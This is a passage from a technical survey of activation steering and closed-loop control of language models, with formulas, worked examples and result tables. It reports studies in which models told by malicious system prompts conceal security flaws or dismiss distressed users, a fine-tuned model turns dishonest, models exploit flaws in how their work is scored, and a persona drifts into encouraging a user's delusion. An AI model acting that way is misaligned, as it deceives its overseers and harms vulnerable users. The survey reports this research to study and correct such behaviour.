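Choosing the answer's opening word produced most of the gain without steering. When Xie began the answer with "to", the same model also solved 52%. In the 2-billion-parameter model, steering reached 19% and the opening word "Since" reached 18%. The edit probably worked mainly by changing the first word or two, after which the model continued from its own text.

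Vitenko's edits at paragraph breaks are a compromise between a single edit and constant steering. They begin after the first 255 tokens of reasoning, and each adds a vector with the same norm as the activation. On GSM8K, using these edits to discourage rechecking cut the number of tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, where rechecking is more often useful, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, and the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts.

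### Why strength has a ceiling

A model's later layers learn to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce. A small edit stays close to that range. A large one can leave it, and the later layers may then turn the activation into nonsense. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, call this validity decay and give it a formula. For a positive strength m, the validity of the edited activation is

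D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)⁻ᵖ

Here m₀ is the strength at which the edited activation is closest to the normal range, L sets how far the activation can move before validity drops, and p sets how steeply validity then falls. Negative strengths have separate values of m₀, L and p.

Xu and colleagues measured two effects of steering on pairs of prepared answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. Preference is the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Utility is the log-odds that the model writes either of them, which is meant to capture whether it can still do the task. They model these as

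preference = (sm + β) D(m) + b

utility = β′ D(m) + b′

where s is the effect of each unit of strength, and the other letters are constants. Strength pushes preference up directly but also reduces validity, while utility only suffers from the loss of validity.

Suppose m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, s = 1 and β′ = 4, with the other constants at zero. At strength 1, validity is 0.8, preference is 0.8 and utility is 3.2. At strength 2, they are 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. At strength 4, validity is only 0.2, so preference falls back to 0.8 and utility falls to 0.8. Steering beyond strength 2 therefore lowers both preference and utility. With p = ½, preference would level off instead of falling.

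In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, preference rose almost linearly with steering strength, then curved and flattened, while utility was highest near zero strength. The formulas explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. This is better evidence for the shape of the trade-off than for its cause, because curves with this many adjustable constants can fit most smooth data, and the researchers used the fit to infer the distance from the normal range instead of measuring it. Their utility measure also covers only prepared answers, so it provides little evidence about the coherence of long texts.

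In-Distribution Steering turns the same idea into a limit that the software can compute for each layer and token. Vogels and colleagues collect activations from prompts that show the desired behaviour and keep only the main directions in which activations vary, enough to account for 40% of the variance. They then rescale these directions by how much the desired examples vary along them. Let u be the current activation's position relative to the centre of the examples, w the steering vector, and ε the distance within which 95% of the examples lie. The method uses the largest α for which

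‖u + αw‖² ≤ ε²

This is a quadratic inequality, so the solution is

α = (−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a, with a = ‖w‖², b = 2w·u and c = ‖u‖² − ε²

For example, let u = (−3, 1), w = (2, 0) and ε² = 5. Then a = 4, b = −12 and c = 5, which gives α = 2.5. The edit moves the activation to (2, 1), on the far edge of the permitted range.

If u were (−3, 3), no strength would bring the activation inside the range. The method would then use α = −b/2a = 1.5, which moves the activation to (0, 3), the closest it can get while still being outside. The method's name therefore slightly overstates what it guarantees. The range also comes from the last tokens of prompts, but the method applies it to generated tokens. It checks each token separately and does not limit how the edits add up over a text.

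### Choosing a strength

Vogels and colleagues compared their method with fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5 on open-ended answers. The table gives their results for steering whether models refuse harmful requests. Among answers that lacked the target behaviour, the percentage is the share that steering corrected. The second number is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

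| Model | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 | In-Distribution Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93%, 6.86 | 69%, 8.15 | 92%, 7.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86%, 6.06 | 94%, 6.44 | 97%, 7.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73%, 5.80 | 5%, 7.58 | 63%, 6.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75%, 5.00 | 66%, 5.99 | 86%, 5.39 |

Suppose a developer accepts a perplexity up to 10% above the lowest in each row and then takes the largest effect.

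- For Gemma-2-2B the limit is 7.55. Only strength 1 meets it.
- For Gemma-2-9B the limit is 6.67. Both fixed strengths meet it, and 1.5 has the larger effect.
- For Llama-3.2-1B the limit is 6.38, which rules out 1.5. Strength 1 beats In-Distribution Steering by 73% to 63%.
- For Llama-3.1-8B the limit is 5.50. In-Distribution Steering meets it and has the largest effect.

The choice of strength does not carry over to other behaviours. When the researchers steered Gemma-2-2B's preference for immediate rewards, steering at strength 1 corrected 2% of answers and at strength 1.5 corrected 22%, with almost the same perplexity. In-Distribution Steering had the largest average effect across three behaviours in all six models they tested, usually with somewhat higher perplexity than steering at strength 1.

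Vogels and colleagues also tested MERA, a method that sets the strength from a probe's reading. When steering refusal, it raised Gemma-2-2B's perplexity to 18.10 and produced strings of disconnected words. They attribute the collapse to MERA's high strength, which averaged 0.28, against 0.12 for their own method. But their method averaged 0.33 on immediate rewards and the text stayed fluent, so the strength at which text breaks down seems to depend on the behaviour and the input.

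### What fixed steering costs

Perplexity alone is not a safe basis for choosing a strength. Izawa and colleagues increased the strength step by step and compared coherence scores with three standard measures. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, declined only after coherence had collapsed. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose about equally whether the researchers amplified or suppressed a persona, although amplifying it damaged coherence at much lower strengths.

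One likely reason is that MMLU needs only a short answer, so errors have no time to build up. Perplexity can also miss problems because repetitive text is easy to predict. A developer using the table above should therefore have a person or a separate model score the coherence of full-length replies before choosing a strength.

Bas and Novak scored full replies, using GPT-4.1 as the judge and 1,000 prompts for each behaviour. Average coherence was 49.3 out of 100 with steering, compared with about 88 when they prompted for the behaviour instead. Relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. As steering strength increased, the behaviour became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

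These averages may overstate the harm from careful steering because they include every trial, and the study tried strengths from 1 to 20 at a single layer. Results also depended on the type of behaviour. Steering slightly outscored prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but scored far lower when the model had to imitate public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). A vector can apparently shift a general tendency more easily than it can supply the facts an imitation needs.

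A steered summary can be compared with its source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models as they summarized conversations, news and scientific papers, usually with 250 articles per setting. For the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.08 without steering. It rose to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2, while a prompt asking for optimism gave 0.27.

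Above strength 2, quality fell substantially in every model. The summaries first included made-up facts that suited the intended tone, then broke down into repeated words. The made-up facts are more worrying for oversight because a summary containing them can still pass a fluency test. Larger models tolerated stronger steering. Combining steering with a prompt reduced the strength needed, from 1.5 to about 0.5 for the same shift in sentiment in Gemma 12B.

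Steering fewer tokens also reduces the damage. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered every token in Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose from 23.0 to 48.6, and the rate of repeated three-word sequences rose from 0.01 to 0.12. When their controller steered about a fifth of the tokens, perplexity rose to 27.2 and the repetition rate to 0.03.

### Adding a vector and taking it away

A strong edit can produce the right answer without recreating the state that the model normally uses. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, where Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. The prompts gave ten examples with the answers shuffled to hide the task, and a steering vector at the last token had to restore it.

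For reference, the researchers copied activations from a prompt with correct examples into every remaining layer. Adding the vector at one layer achieved 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But the vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on the shuffled and correct prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to that typical length, it achieved less than 2% of the reference effect. Copying in the correct prompt's activation at one layer did no better.

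By contrast, Ma and Rui could change many of Gemma-3-27B's rhymes by patching a natural activation at one layer of the newline. If an edit works only when it is dozens of times larger than any natural change, the model probably does not keep a usable plan at that place. Shih and colleagues' test also used short answers, which would hide most of the damage such an edit could do to a longer text.

They then tested whether the model converts an early edit into a state that no longer depends on the added vector. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, which kept everything the layers in between had computed. If those layers had built a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction.

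In all 14 cases (seven vectors in each of two models), the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of the effect first survived when the subtraction came at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. By those depths, comparison directions also affected the answer, so the surviving effect is weak evidence of a lasting representation of the task.

This test concerns depth in the network, not later tokens, because all the layers involved were processing the last token of the prompt. An edit may depend on the added vector through most of the layers and still change the first word of the answer, which then stays in the text.

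Another experiment by Shih and colleagues did follow an edit over later tokens. They trained models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each move. They changed the internal value of one written state without changing the visible token. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind.

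In the second version, when the model continued by itself, it followed the edited value in about 86% of cases at each of the next three states. The effect was weaker in the first version but still above chance. The researchers edited only one token, and the states the model wrote afterwards carried the change forward.

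## Feedback during the writing: when and how much to correct

Steering on a fixed schedule is equally strong whether or not a sentence is already on target. Closed-loop methods take readings while the model writes and use them to decide which tokens to edit and how strongly. The methods in this section all respond to the text written so far, and none targets planning points.

### One turn of the loop

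A typical loop repeats five steps for every token.

1. The model processes the latest token up to a chosen layer, and the software reads the activation there, usually as the dot product vᵀh.
2. The software compares the reading with a setpoint or a threshold.
3. From the result, it decides whether to edit this token and how strongly.
4. It edits the activation, and the remaining layers process the changed version.
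5. The model writes the next token, which becomes the input for the next turn.

The simplest method is to steer whenever the current reading is below a threshold. Eshraghi and colleagues' version, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), is a memoryless gate, meaning that each decision depends only on the current activation. One stray word in a good passage therefore triggers an edit as easily as a word in a passage that has been off target for some time.

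Their main method, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), adds a memory. Each gate has a budget, the share of tokens it may steer. At equal budgets, any difference in results comes from which tokens each gate steers.

### A gate with a memory

CLABS first converts each reading into an alignment score:

ŝₜ = (uᵀhₜ − μ) / σ

Here u is the steering vector, reversed if the aim is to suppress a property, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the readings on calibration texts. A score of 1 means that the activation is one standard deviation closer to the desired behaviour than usual. Given a setpoint s*, the controller computes

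error: eₜ = s* − ŝₜ

leaky integral: ēₜ = (1 − β) ēₜ₋₁ + β eₜ

steering probability: pₜ = p₀ + κₚeₜ + κᵢēₜ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The leaky integral is a fading average of recent errors, and β sets how quickly it fades. The gains κₚ and κᵢ set how strongly the controller responds to the current error and to the average. The baseline p₀ is the steering probability when the current error and the average are both zero. The software then steers the token with probability pₜ.

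In the experiments, κₚ was 1, κᵢ and β were both 0.2, and the setpoint was 0.75. With β at 0.2, the memory covers roughly the last five tokens, which is short compared with a paragraph.

The memory makes the gate respond more to a lasting error than to a fluctuating one. If the error stays at e, the leaky integral approaches e, and the two terms together add (κₚ + κᵢ)e to the probability. If the error changes sign at every token, the integral approaches only β/(2 − β) times the current error. With the gains above, a lasting error adds 1.2e and a fluctuating one adds about 1.02e, a difference of only about 17%.

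### When the loop is stable

To find out which gains are safe, Eshraghi and colleagues turn their simple law for text into an equation for the next token's score:

ŝₜ₊₁ = φŝₜ + (1 − φ)β₀ + g mₜ + ηₜ

The persistence φ is the fraction of the score that carries over from one token to the next, and β₀ is the level at which the score settles without steering. The term mₜ is 1 if the token is steered and 0 if not, g is the effect of steering one token, and ηₜ is random variation. Combining this law with the controller, and leaving out the random terms, gives

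eₜ₊₁ = a eₜ − gκᵢēₜ + N

with a = φ − gκₚ and N = (1 − φ)(s* − β₀) − g p₀

The current error and the leaky integral together form a pair of numbers that a fixed 2 × 2 matrix updates at each token. A disturbance dies out if both eigenvalues of this matrix are smaller than 1 in size. A standard test for such matrices leads to a sufficient condition:

0 ≤ a < 1 and 0 ≤ gκᵢ < (2 − β)(1 + a) / β

The requirement that a is not negative means that the response to the current error never overshoots and reverses its sign. The upper limit on κᵢ is looser when the memory is longer. If both parts hold, the average error converges to a fixed level, and random variation keeps individual errors within a bounded spread around it. That level is

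e = N / (1 − φ + g(κₚ + κᵢ))

Stronger feedback shrinks this remaining error, but no feedback strength within the stable range removes it. The leaky integral gives old errors less and less weight, so it levels off at the same value as the error, whereas a true integral would keep growing as long as the error persisted.

### The equations at work

Suppose φ = 0.8, g = 0.5, the setpoint is 1, and the score would settle at 0 without steering. Let κₚ = 0.4, κᵢ = 0.2, β = 0.1 and p₀ = 0.2. Then a = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and gκᵢ = 0.1 is far below its limit of 30.4, so the loop is stable.

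At the first token, the score is 0, the error is 1 and the leaky integral is 0.1. The steering probability is 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62, so steering adds an average of 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31 to the next score. The table continues the calculation, using the average effect of each random draw, and repeats it with κₚ increased to 4.

| Token | Score, κₚ = 0.4 | Probability, κₚ = 0.4 | Score, κₚ = 4 | Probability, κₚ = 4 |
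|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 1.09 | 0.00 |
| Long run | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.86 and 1.07 in turn | 0.77 and 0 in turn |

At the lower gain, N is 0.2 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the error settles at 0.1 / (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.2. Without feedback, the gate would steer 20% of tokens at random, and the error would settle at 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.

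Part of this improvement comes from the loop steering 32% of tokens instead of 20%. A random gate that steered 32% would also bring the average score to 0.8. Eshraghi and colleagues point out that if every edit had the same effect, the choice of tokens would not change the average result. The case for feedback at a fixed budget therefore depends on some tokens responding to steering more than others, which the law leaves out.

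When κₚ is 4, a is −1.2, and each correction overshoots. If the probability had no limits, the errors would be 1, −1.11, 1.43, −1.63, eventually growing by about 21% per token. But a probability must stay between 0 and 1, so the score only swings between about 0.86 and 1.07. The average is closer to the setpoint than at the lower gain, but the controller alternates between steering most of the time and not steering at all.

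The condition is stricter than stability requires. With the other values unchanged, it allows κₚ up to 1.6, but the equations remain stable up to about 3.59. Between these values, the error changes sign from token to token but still shrinks toward zero.

For the gains in the experiments, the condition reduces to g ≤ φ, so a developer must measure both in their model before relying on the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. Since κₚ was 1 and the score is in standard deviations, a change of one standard deviation in the score moves the probability across its entire range. If scores under steering follow a bell curve as wide as the one in calibration, the theorem can apply to at most about 38% of tokens. For the rest, CLABS acts as an on-off switch, much like the memoryless gate.

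### Results at equal budgets

Eshraghi and colleagues tested both gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering to reduce toxicity or to induce fear or sadness. Classifiers scored continuations of up to 128 tokens. The comparison included a gate that steered at randomly chosen tokens and others that steered where the model's next-word prediction was uncertain.

CFP and CLABS had the largest effects among the budgeted gates for both models and all three targets. At the smallest budgets, their effects were two to three times those of the random and uncertainty gates. For fear and sadness, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering every token while steering about half of them.

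The fluency results come from 200 general instructions with answers of up to 256 tokens. The table gives perplexity.

| Model and target | No steering | Every token | CLABS, 20% | CLABS, 50% | CLABS, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, less toxicity | 23.0 | 41.2 | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fear | 23.0 | 48.6 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, less toxicity | 21.4 | 36.9 | 21.3 | 22.3 | 24.6 |
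| Llama 3.1 8B, sadness | 21.4 | 40.3 | 21.9 | 23.6 | 27.4 |

Steering fewer tokens explains only part of the advantage. When a random gate steered half the tokens towards fear in Gemma, perplexity was 33.1, compared with 25.4 for CLABS. Both used the same steering, including steps that kept each activation at its original length and discouraged repetition.

The leaky integral contributed less than the current error did. In a test on Gemma with 64-token continuations and half of the tokens steered, random steering reduced the toxicity score by 0.12. Using only the current error reduced it by 0.21, and adding the leaky integral increased the reduction to 0.24. Each figure has a standard deviation of 0.02. This fits the calculation above, in which a lasting error raises the probability only slightly more than a fluctuating one.

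Answer quality also depended on the target. For toxicity reduction, two language-model judges preferred CLABS's answers to unsteered ones slightly more often than not at every budget. For fear, they preferred the unsteered answers, and CLABS won only 41% to 43% of comparisons at an 80% budget. The memoryless gate did as well or slightly better in most of these comparisons, although CLABS had the lowest perplexity.

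### Editing only below a threshold

CLABS varies how often it steers but keeps the strength fixed, whereas *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) varies the strength. The paper trains a simple probe, a logistic regression, to distinguish activations in honest replies from those in dishonest ones, or compassionate replies from dismissive ones. The probe supplies the steering direction v and a decision boundary m, and the paper's two methods edit a token's activation only if its reading ρ is below m.

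- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves the reading to a fixed target, μ⁺ + ασ⁺, where μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation for the good examples.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) adds 2α(m − ρ) to the reading. With α = 1, this places it as far above the boundary as it was below.

For example, suppose the boundary is 2 and the target is 6. StTP moves readings of 1 and 1.9 to 6, while StMP with α = 1 moves them to 3 and 2.1. Neither method changes readings above the boundary, such as 2.1. StMP's correction is proportional to how far a reading falls below the boundary, while StTP makes a large correction even when the reading is just below it.

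The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. In one threat model, a malicious system prompt told the model to conceal a failure, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. In the other, it told the model to dismiss people in distress. A separate model scored the replies from 0 to 100. Each table cell gives the honesty or compassion score, then the coherence score, at the best settings from a sweep of layers and strengths.

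| Condition | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93, 95 | 81, 94 | 94, 95 | 83, 95 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24, 94 | 25, 88 | 31, 94 | 20, 91 |
| Constant steering | 75, 89 | 78, 87 | 80, 93 | 71, 95 |
| StTP | 77, 87 | 75, 91 | 66, 92 | 77, 95 |
| StMP | 62, 89 | 71, 95 | 54, 93 | 78, 95 |

By these scores, the threshold methods were not better overall on single replies. Constant steering restored honesty in Qwen better than either of them, with similar coherence. The differences were clearer on ordinary tasks. Steering for honesty lowered Llama's MMLU score from 82.2 to about 69 with constant steering, but only to 78.9 with StMP.

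StTP did worse than constant steering on this test, at 65.8. In Llama, activations from neutral questions often fell near or below the honesty boundary, so StTP edited harmless text as if it were dishonest. Its target was also extreme, at 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply, though that figure is based on averages, which vary less than single tokens. StMP makes only small edits to activations just below the boundary, so it does less harm when the boundary is slightly wrong.

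The threshold methods also worked better over several turns. In ten-turn conversations with a simulated user in distress, all three methods restored compassion, but coherence declined under constant steering. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% under constant steering and stayed level under StMP. These conversations are better evidence for long texts than the single replies, although the simulated user was another copy of the model.

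Much of the effect came from steering the model while it processed the prompt. The results in the table come from steering every token, including those of the malicious prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply, StTP raised Llama's honesty from 24 to 42 instead of 77. The difference was smaller for compassion, which reached 62 instead of 75. Correcting how the model processes its instructions may therefore matter more than correcting its reply token by token, at least when the instructions caused the problem.

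The same honesty direction also worked when the problem came from training rather than a malicious prompt. A version of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice scored 46.2% on MASK, an honesty benchmark. StTP raised the score to 79.4% and StMP to 74.6%. The misbehaviour rate fell less, from 40.7 to between 20 and 25.

### Going back ten tokens

All of these methods leave the written text in place, so if the model has already written a false claim, an edit can change only what follows it. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) adds backtracking, which deletes recent tokens and has the model write them again.

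Their method reads 24 attention heads after each token. A probe on each head estimates how likely the answer is to be untruthful, and the software averages the estimates. If the average exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set between 0.4 and 0.5, the software deletes the last ten tokens. The model then rewrites them and continues the answer, with steering on from that point. The steering strength is proportional to the average that triggered the deletion.

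The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of answers that are truthful multiplied by the percentage that are informative.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5% |
| Constant steering | 76.1% |
| Deciding from the question alone | 72.6% |
| Steering after detection, without rewriting | 62.1% |
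| Rewriting ten tokens, strength based on the reading | 80.6% |
| Rewriting ten tokens, fixed strength | 82.1% |

Steering after detection did worse than no steering unless the model also rewrote the recent tokens. By the time the probe reacted, the answer was probably already committed to a false claim, and steering then disturbed the rest of the answer without removing that claim. This is good evidence that timing matters, but TruthfulQA answers are short, and ten tokens can be much of an answer. In a long report, the claim where the text first went wrong could be hundreds of tokens back.

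The comparison doesn't clearly support adjusting the strength, since a fixed strength scored slightly higher. On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, adjusting the strength worked better than fixing it, improving accuracy from 43.0% to 48.7%. Backtracking raised the share of truthful answers from 66.8% to 93.9% but lowered the share of informative ones from 99.5% to 85.8%.

Each rewrite uses only ten extra tokens, but a service that displays text as the model writes it would have to either hold back the last ten tokens or let users see passages disappear.

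### Keeping a persona within range

A long conversation gives a model more opportunities to stray from its usual role as a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far models stray in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average activation when it plays the roles.

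They then let other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four subject areas. Readings along the axis stayed in the assistant's range during coding and writing help, but fell in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of the model's own nature. In a separate test, lower readings on one turn correlated with more harmful answers on the next (0.39 to 0.52).

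To limit this drift, the researchers use activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(vᵀh − τ, 0)

If the reading vᵀh is at or above the threshold τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If τ is 4 and the reading is 2.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the edit adds 1.5v and raises the reading to 4. Despite its name, the method sets a lower limit here. Each edit depends only on the current reading and adds exactly the shortfall, so it cannot push the reading past τ at the layer where it acts.

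Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so Lu and colleagues capped eight neighbouring layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B. They set τ at the 25th percentile of readings across the role-playing and normal answers, which was close to the average reading for the normal assistant. On prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced their rate by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability tests.

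In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without capping, Qwen encouraged the belief. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping on, Qwen answered more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion. A real user might have responded differently to the more cautious replies, so the replay shows how capping changes Qwen's answers but not how the conversation would have gone.

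The drift seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10% in how far the reading moved from the previous reply. When the user returned to practical questions, the reading could recover without steering. This favors a memoryless method, although the user's messages also depend on the conversation so far. Whether the model's own errors build up over a long text is a separate question.

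*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies upper and lower limits to every token of a model's reasoning to stop it from exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. The upper limits reduce unwanted content, and the lower limits add otherwise absent references to the model's written guidelines. Thresholds with a stronger effect also change more of the ordinary reasoning.

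A threshold may also need recalibration when the text changes, for example to another language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares Qwen 3 32B's default state in other languages with the limits that Lu and colleagues set for it in English, and finds that the limits do not transfer. If a language's normal readings are below the English limit, capping would edit even ordinary answers in that language.

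### What the sensors measure

Each of these sensors measures how closely the model currently matches a trait, such as honesty or an assistant-like manner. They are useful for detecting a change of tone or an answer that is becoming untruthful. But a high honesty reading at the start of a paragraph does not predict which claim the model will make at the end.

Even the trait a model is showing now is hard to measure. Lu and colleagues found that the *angel* and *demon* roles were about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers. A controller that uses only this distance would correct both about equally.

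Steering can also restore an internal reading without restoring the behaviour. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports this for Qwen 3 32B, whose manner had drifted during long coding sessions. Steering at layer 32 moved the reading back towards the normal assistant, and stronger steering moved it further, but the visible behaviour, as scored by another model, did not recover. The test covered one layer and a few strengths, so a different edit might have worked.

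This failure is especially likely when the controller reads and edits along the same direction, because the edit then raises the reading regardless of its effect on later layers. A separate measurement, such as a classifier run on the finished sentence, would better show whether the edit worked.

A robot's movement can be measured more directly. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the setpoint for making a robot move higher is twice the initial height. A few properties of writing, such as length or the presence of a word, are as easy to measure, but honesty and coherence are not.

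### What a loop at planning points would need

A feedback loop that acts at planning points would read the model's plan for the next passage and correct it before the passage begins. To do this, it would need to detect those points. In couplets by Gemma-3-27B, it can wait for the newline. No marker in prose is supported by comparable evidence. Paragraph breaks, where Vitenko applied edits, are easy to detect but may not be planning points.

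The software would need to read the planned word or claim at that moment. Its probe would have to pass a patching test as well as an accuracy test. In Qwen3-32B, a probe can read the coming rhyme at the newline, but changing the activation there has almost no effect on the line. A loop built on that probe would detect an unwanted rhyme, edit the activation, and then read the desired rhyme, but the text would barely change.

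The setpoint would also differ, because a plan would need a set of acceptable or forbidden continuations instead of the level on a scale used for a trait. The edit would have to suppress one plan and usually supply another. A list of rhyming words is easy to write down, but it is much harder to specify every unacceptable claim in a medical answer and find a direction for each.

Timing would also be difficult, because the edit's result appears several tokens later. In the worked example, 0.8 of each score carries over to the next token, so only about 17% (0.8⁸) of a push remains after eight tokens. A plan at a newline can still affect the rhyme, because the model can read it from the cache at the end of the line. The law behind CLABS has no term for such an effect that skips tokens, so its stability condition would not cover the loop.

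A controller that measured the effect of its edit by the line's final word would get no feedback until the line was nearly complete. If it kept correcting in the meantime, it would overshoot. It should therefore make one edit and wait, or check the plan again at a later layer with a probe that does not share the steering direction.

When the passage is complete, the software could compare it with the intended plan and rewrite it if necessary. The rewrite should start from the planning point, since going back a fixed ten tokens would miss the newline in a longer line. Patching Gemma-3-27B at the newline changed the rhyme 67% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 89% with two attempts and 96% with three. The real chances are probably lower, because the edit is likely to fail every time on some lines.

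A fair test would compare one edit at each planning point with the same number of edits chosen by CLABS, in multi-paragraph texts. It would measure whether the intended content appears, whether the surrounding sentences lead up to it, and how often the loop changes passages that needed no correction.

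## Controllers across layers and with lookahead, and what their guarantees cover

CLABS and the threshold methods correct a text token by token as it grows. Other controllers correct an activation as it passes through the layers while the model computes a single token. Others look ahead and choose an edit, or a piece of text, for its expected effect on what comes later. Some of these methods come with theorems, but readers can easily mistake a theorem about layers for one about the text. None of the experiments targeted planning points.

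### PID control through the layers

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the standard type in industry, sums three responses to an error. Nguyen and colleagues apply it to a language model, with the layer number in place of time. Their setpoint at layer k is the average activation on examples with the desired property. The error e(k) is that average minus the average on examples without the property, the familiar difference of means. An ordinary steering vector is therefore an error signal, and adding it at strength α is proportional control with gain α.

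Near its usual activations, each layer acts roughly like a matrix A. The error then changes from one layer to the next as

e(k+1) = A [e(k) − u(k)] + w(k)

where u(k) is the edit and w(k) is a disturbance, which collects what the average matrix leaves out, such as differences between examples.

As in the heated room, proportional control leaves an offset, here because of the disturbance. In a simple example, the state is a single number instead of a vector, A = 1, the starting error is 1 and the disturbance is 0.1 at every layer. With a gain of 0.5, each layer halves the error and adds 0.1, so the error goes from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 and eventually settles at 0.2. With a gain of 1, the edit removes the whole error, but the next layer adds a new error of 0.1.

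PID steering uses the edit

u(k) = Kₚ e(k) + Kᵢ [e(0) + … + e(k−1)] + K_d [e(k) − e(k−1)]

In the example, an integral gain Kᵢ of 0.1 brings the final error to zero because the accumulated sum eventually supplies the 0.1 needed to cancel the disturbance. The error first overshoots to −0.16 at layer 7 because the sum is still large when the error reaches zero. The derivative term responds to the change in the error since the last layer and is meant to damp this overshoot.

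Nguyen and colleagues prove that the loop with proportional and integral terms is stable if q + Mh < 1. Here q is an upper bound on the fraction of an error that survives one layer after the proportional edit, M is an upper bound on how much a layer can magnify a difference between activations, and h is the size of the integral gain. In the example, q = 0.5, M = 1 and h = 0.1, so the sum is 0.6 and the loop is stable. When the condition holds, bounded disturbances produce bounded errors, and the integral term cancels only the part of the disturbance that an edit can reach through the next layer. They also prove that some positive derivative gain keeps the loop stable without making the first overshoot larger.

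The theorems cover only an average error as it passes from layer to layer. They don't include later tokens, so they guarantee nothing about the text a thousand tokens on. The idea of a settled error also fits real models loosely, because the error may not settle within a few dozen layers. One demonstration used a randomly initialized model with 150 layers, though the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B showed the same pattern.

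The feedback also takes place before the model writes anything. The researchers compute the vectors layer by layer from averages over training examples, and the software then adds the same vectors for every text. In the terms used for CLABS, this is open-loop steering.

On 1,000 prompts likely to elicit toxic text, the vectors cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama 3 8B. Without the integral and derivative terms, the same procedure reached 0.68% and 1.21%. The further reduction from these terms is about as large as the reported variation between runs, so most of the benefit came from proportional control.

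### Linear optimal control

A PID controller reacts to errors that have already occurred. Linear optimal control also accounts for how later layers will change each edit. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) applies a classical form of it, the linear quadratic regulator.

The method starts with a linear model of each layer. If an activation differs by a small amount δz from a reference activation at layer k, it differs by about A_k δz at the next layer, where A_k is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The reference is the average activation on examples with the desired property. Computing Jacobians for every new text would be slow, so the method computes one per layer and reuses it.

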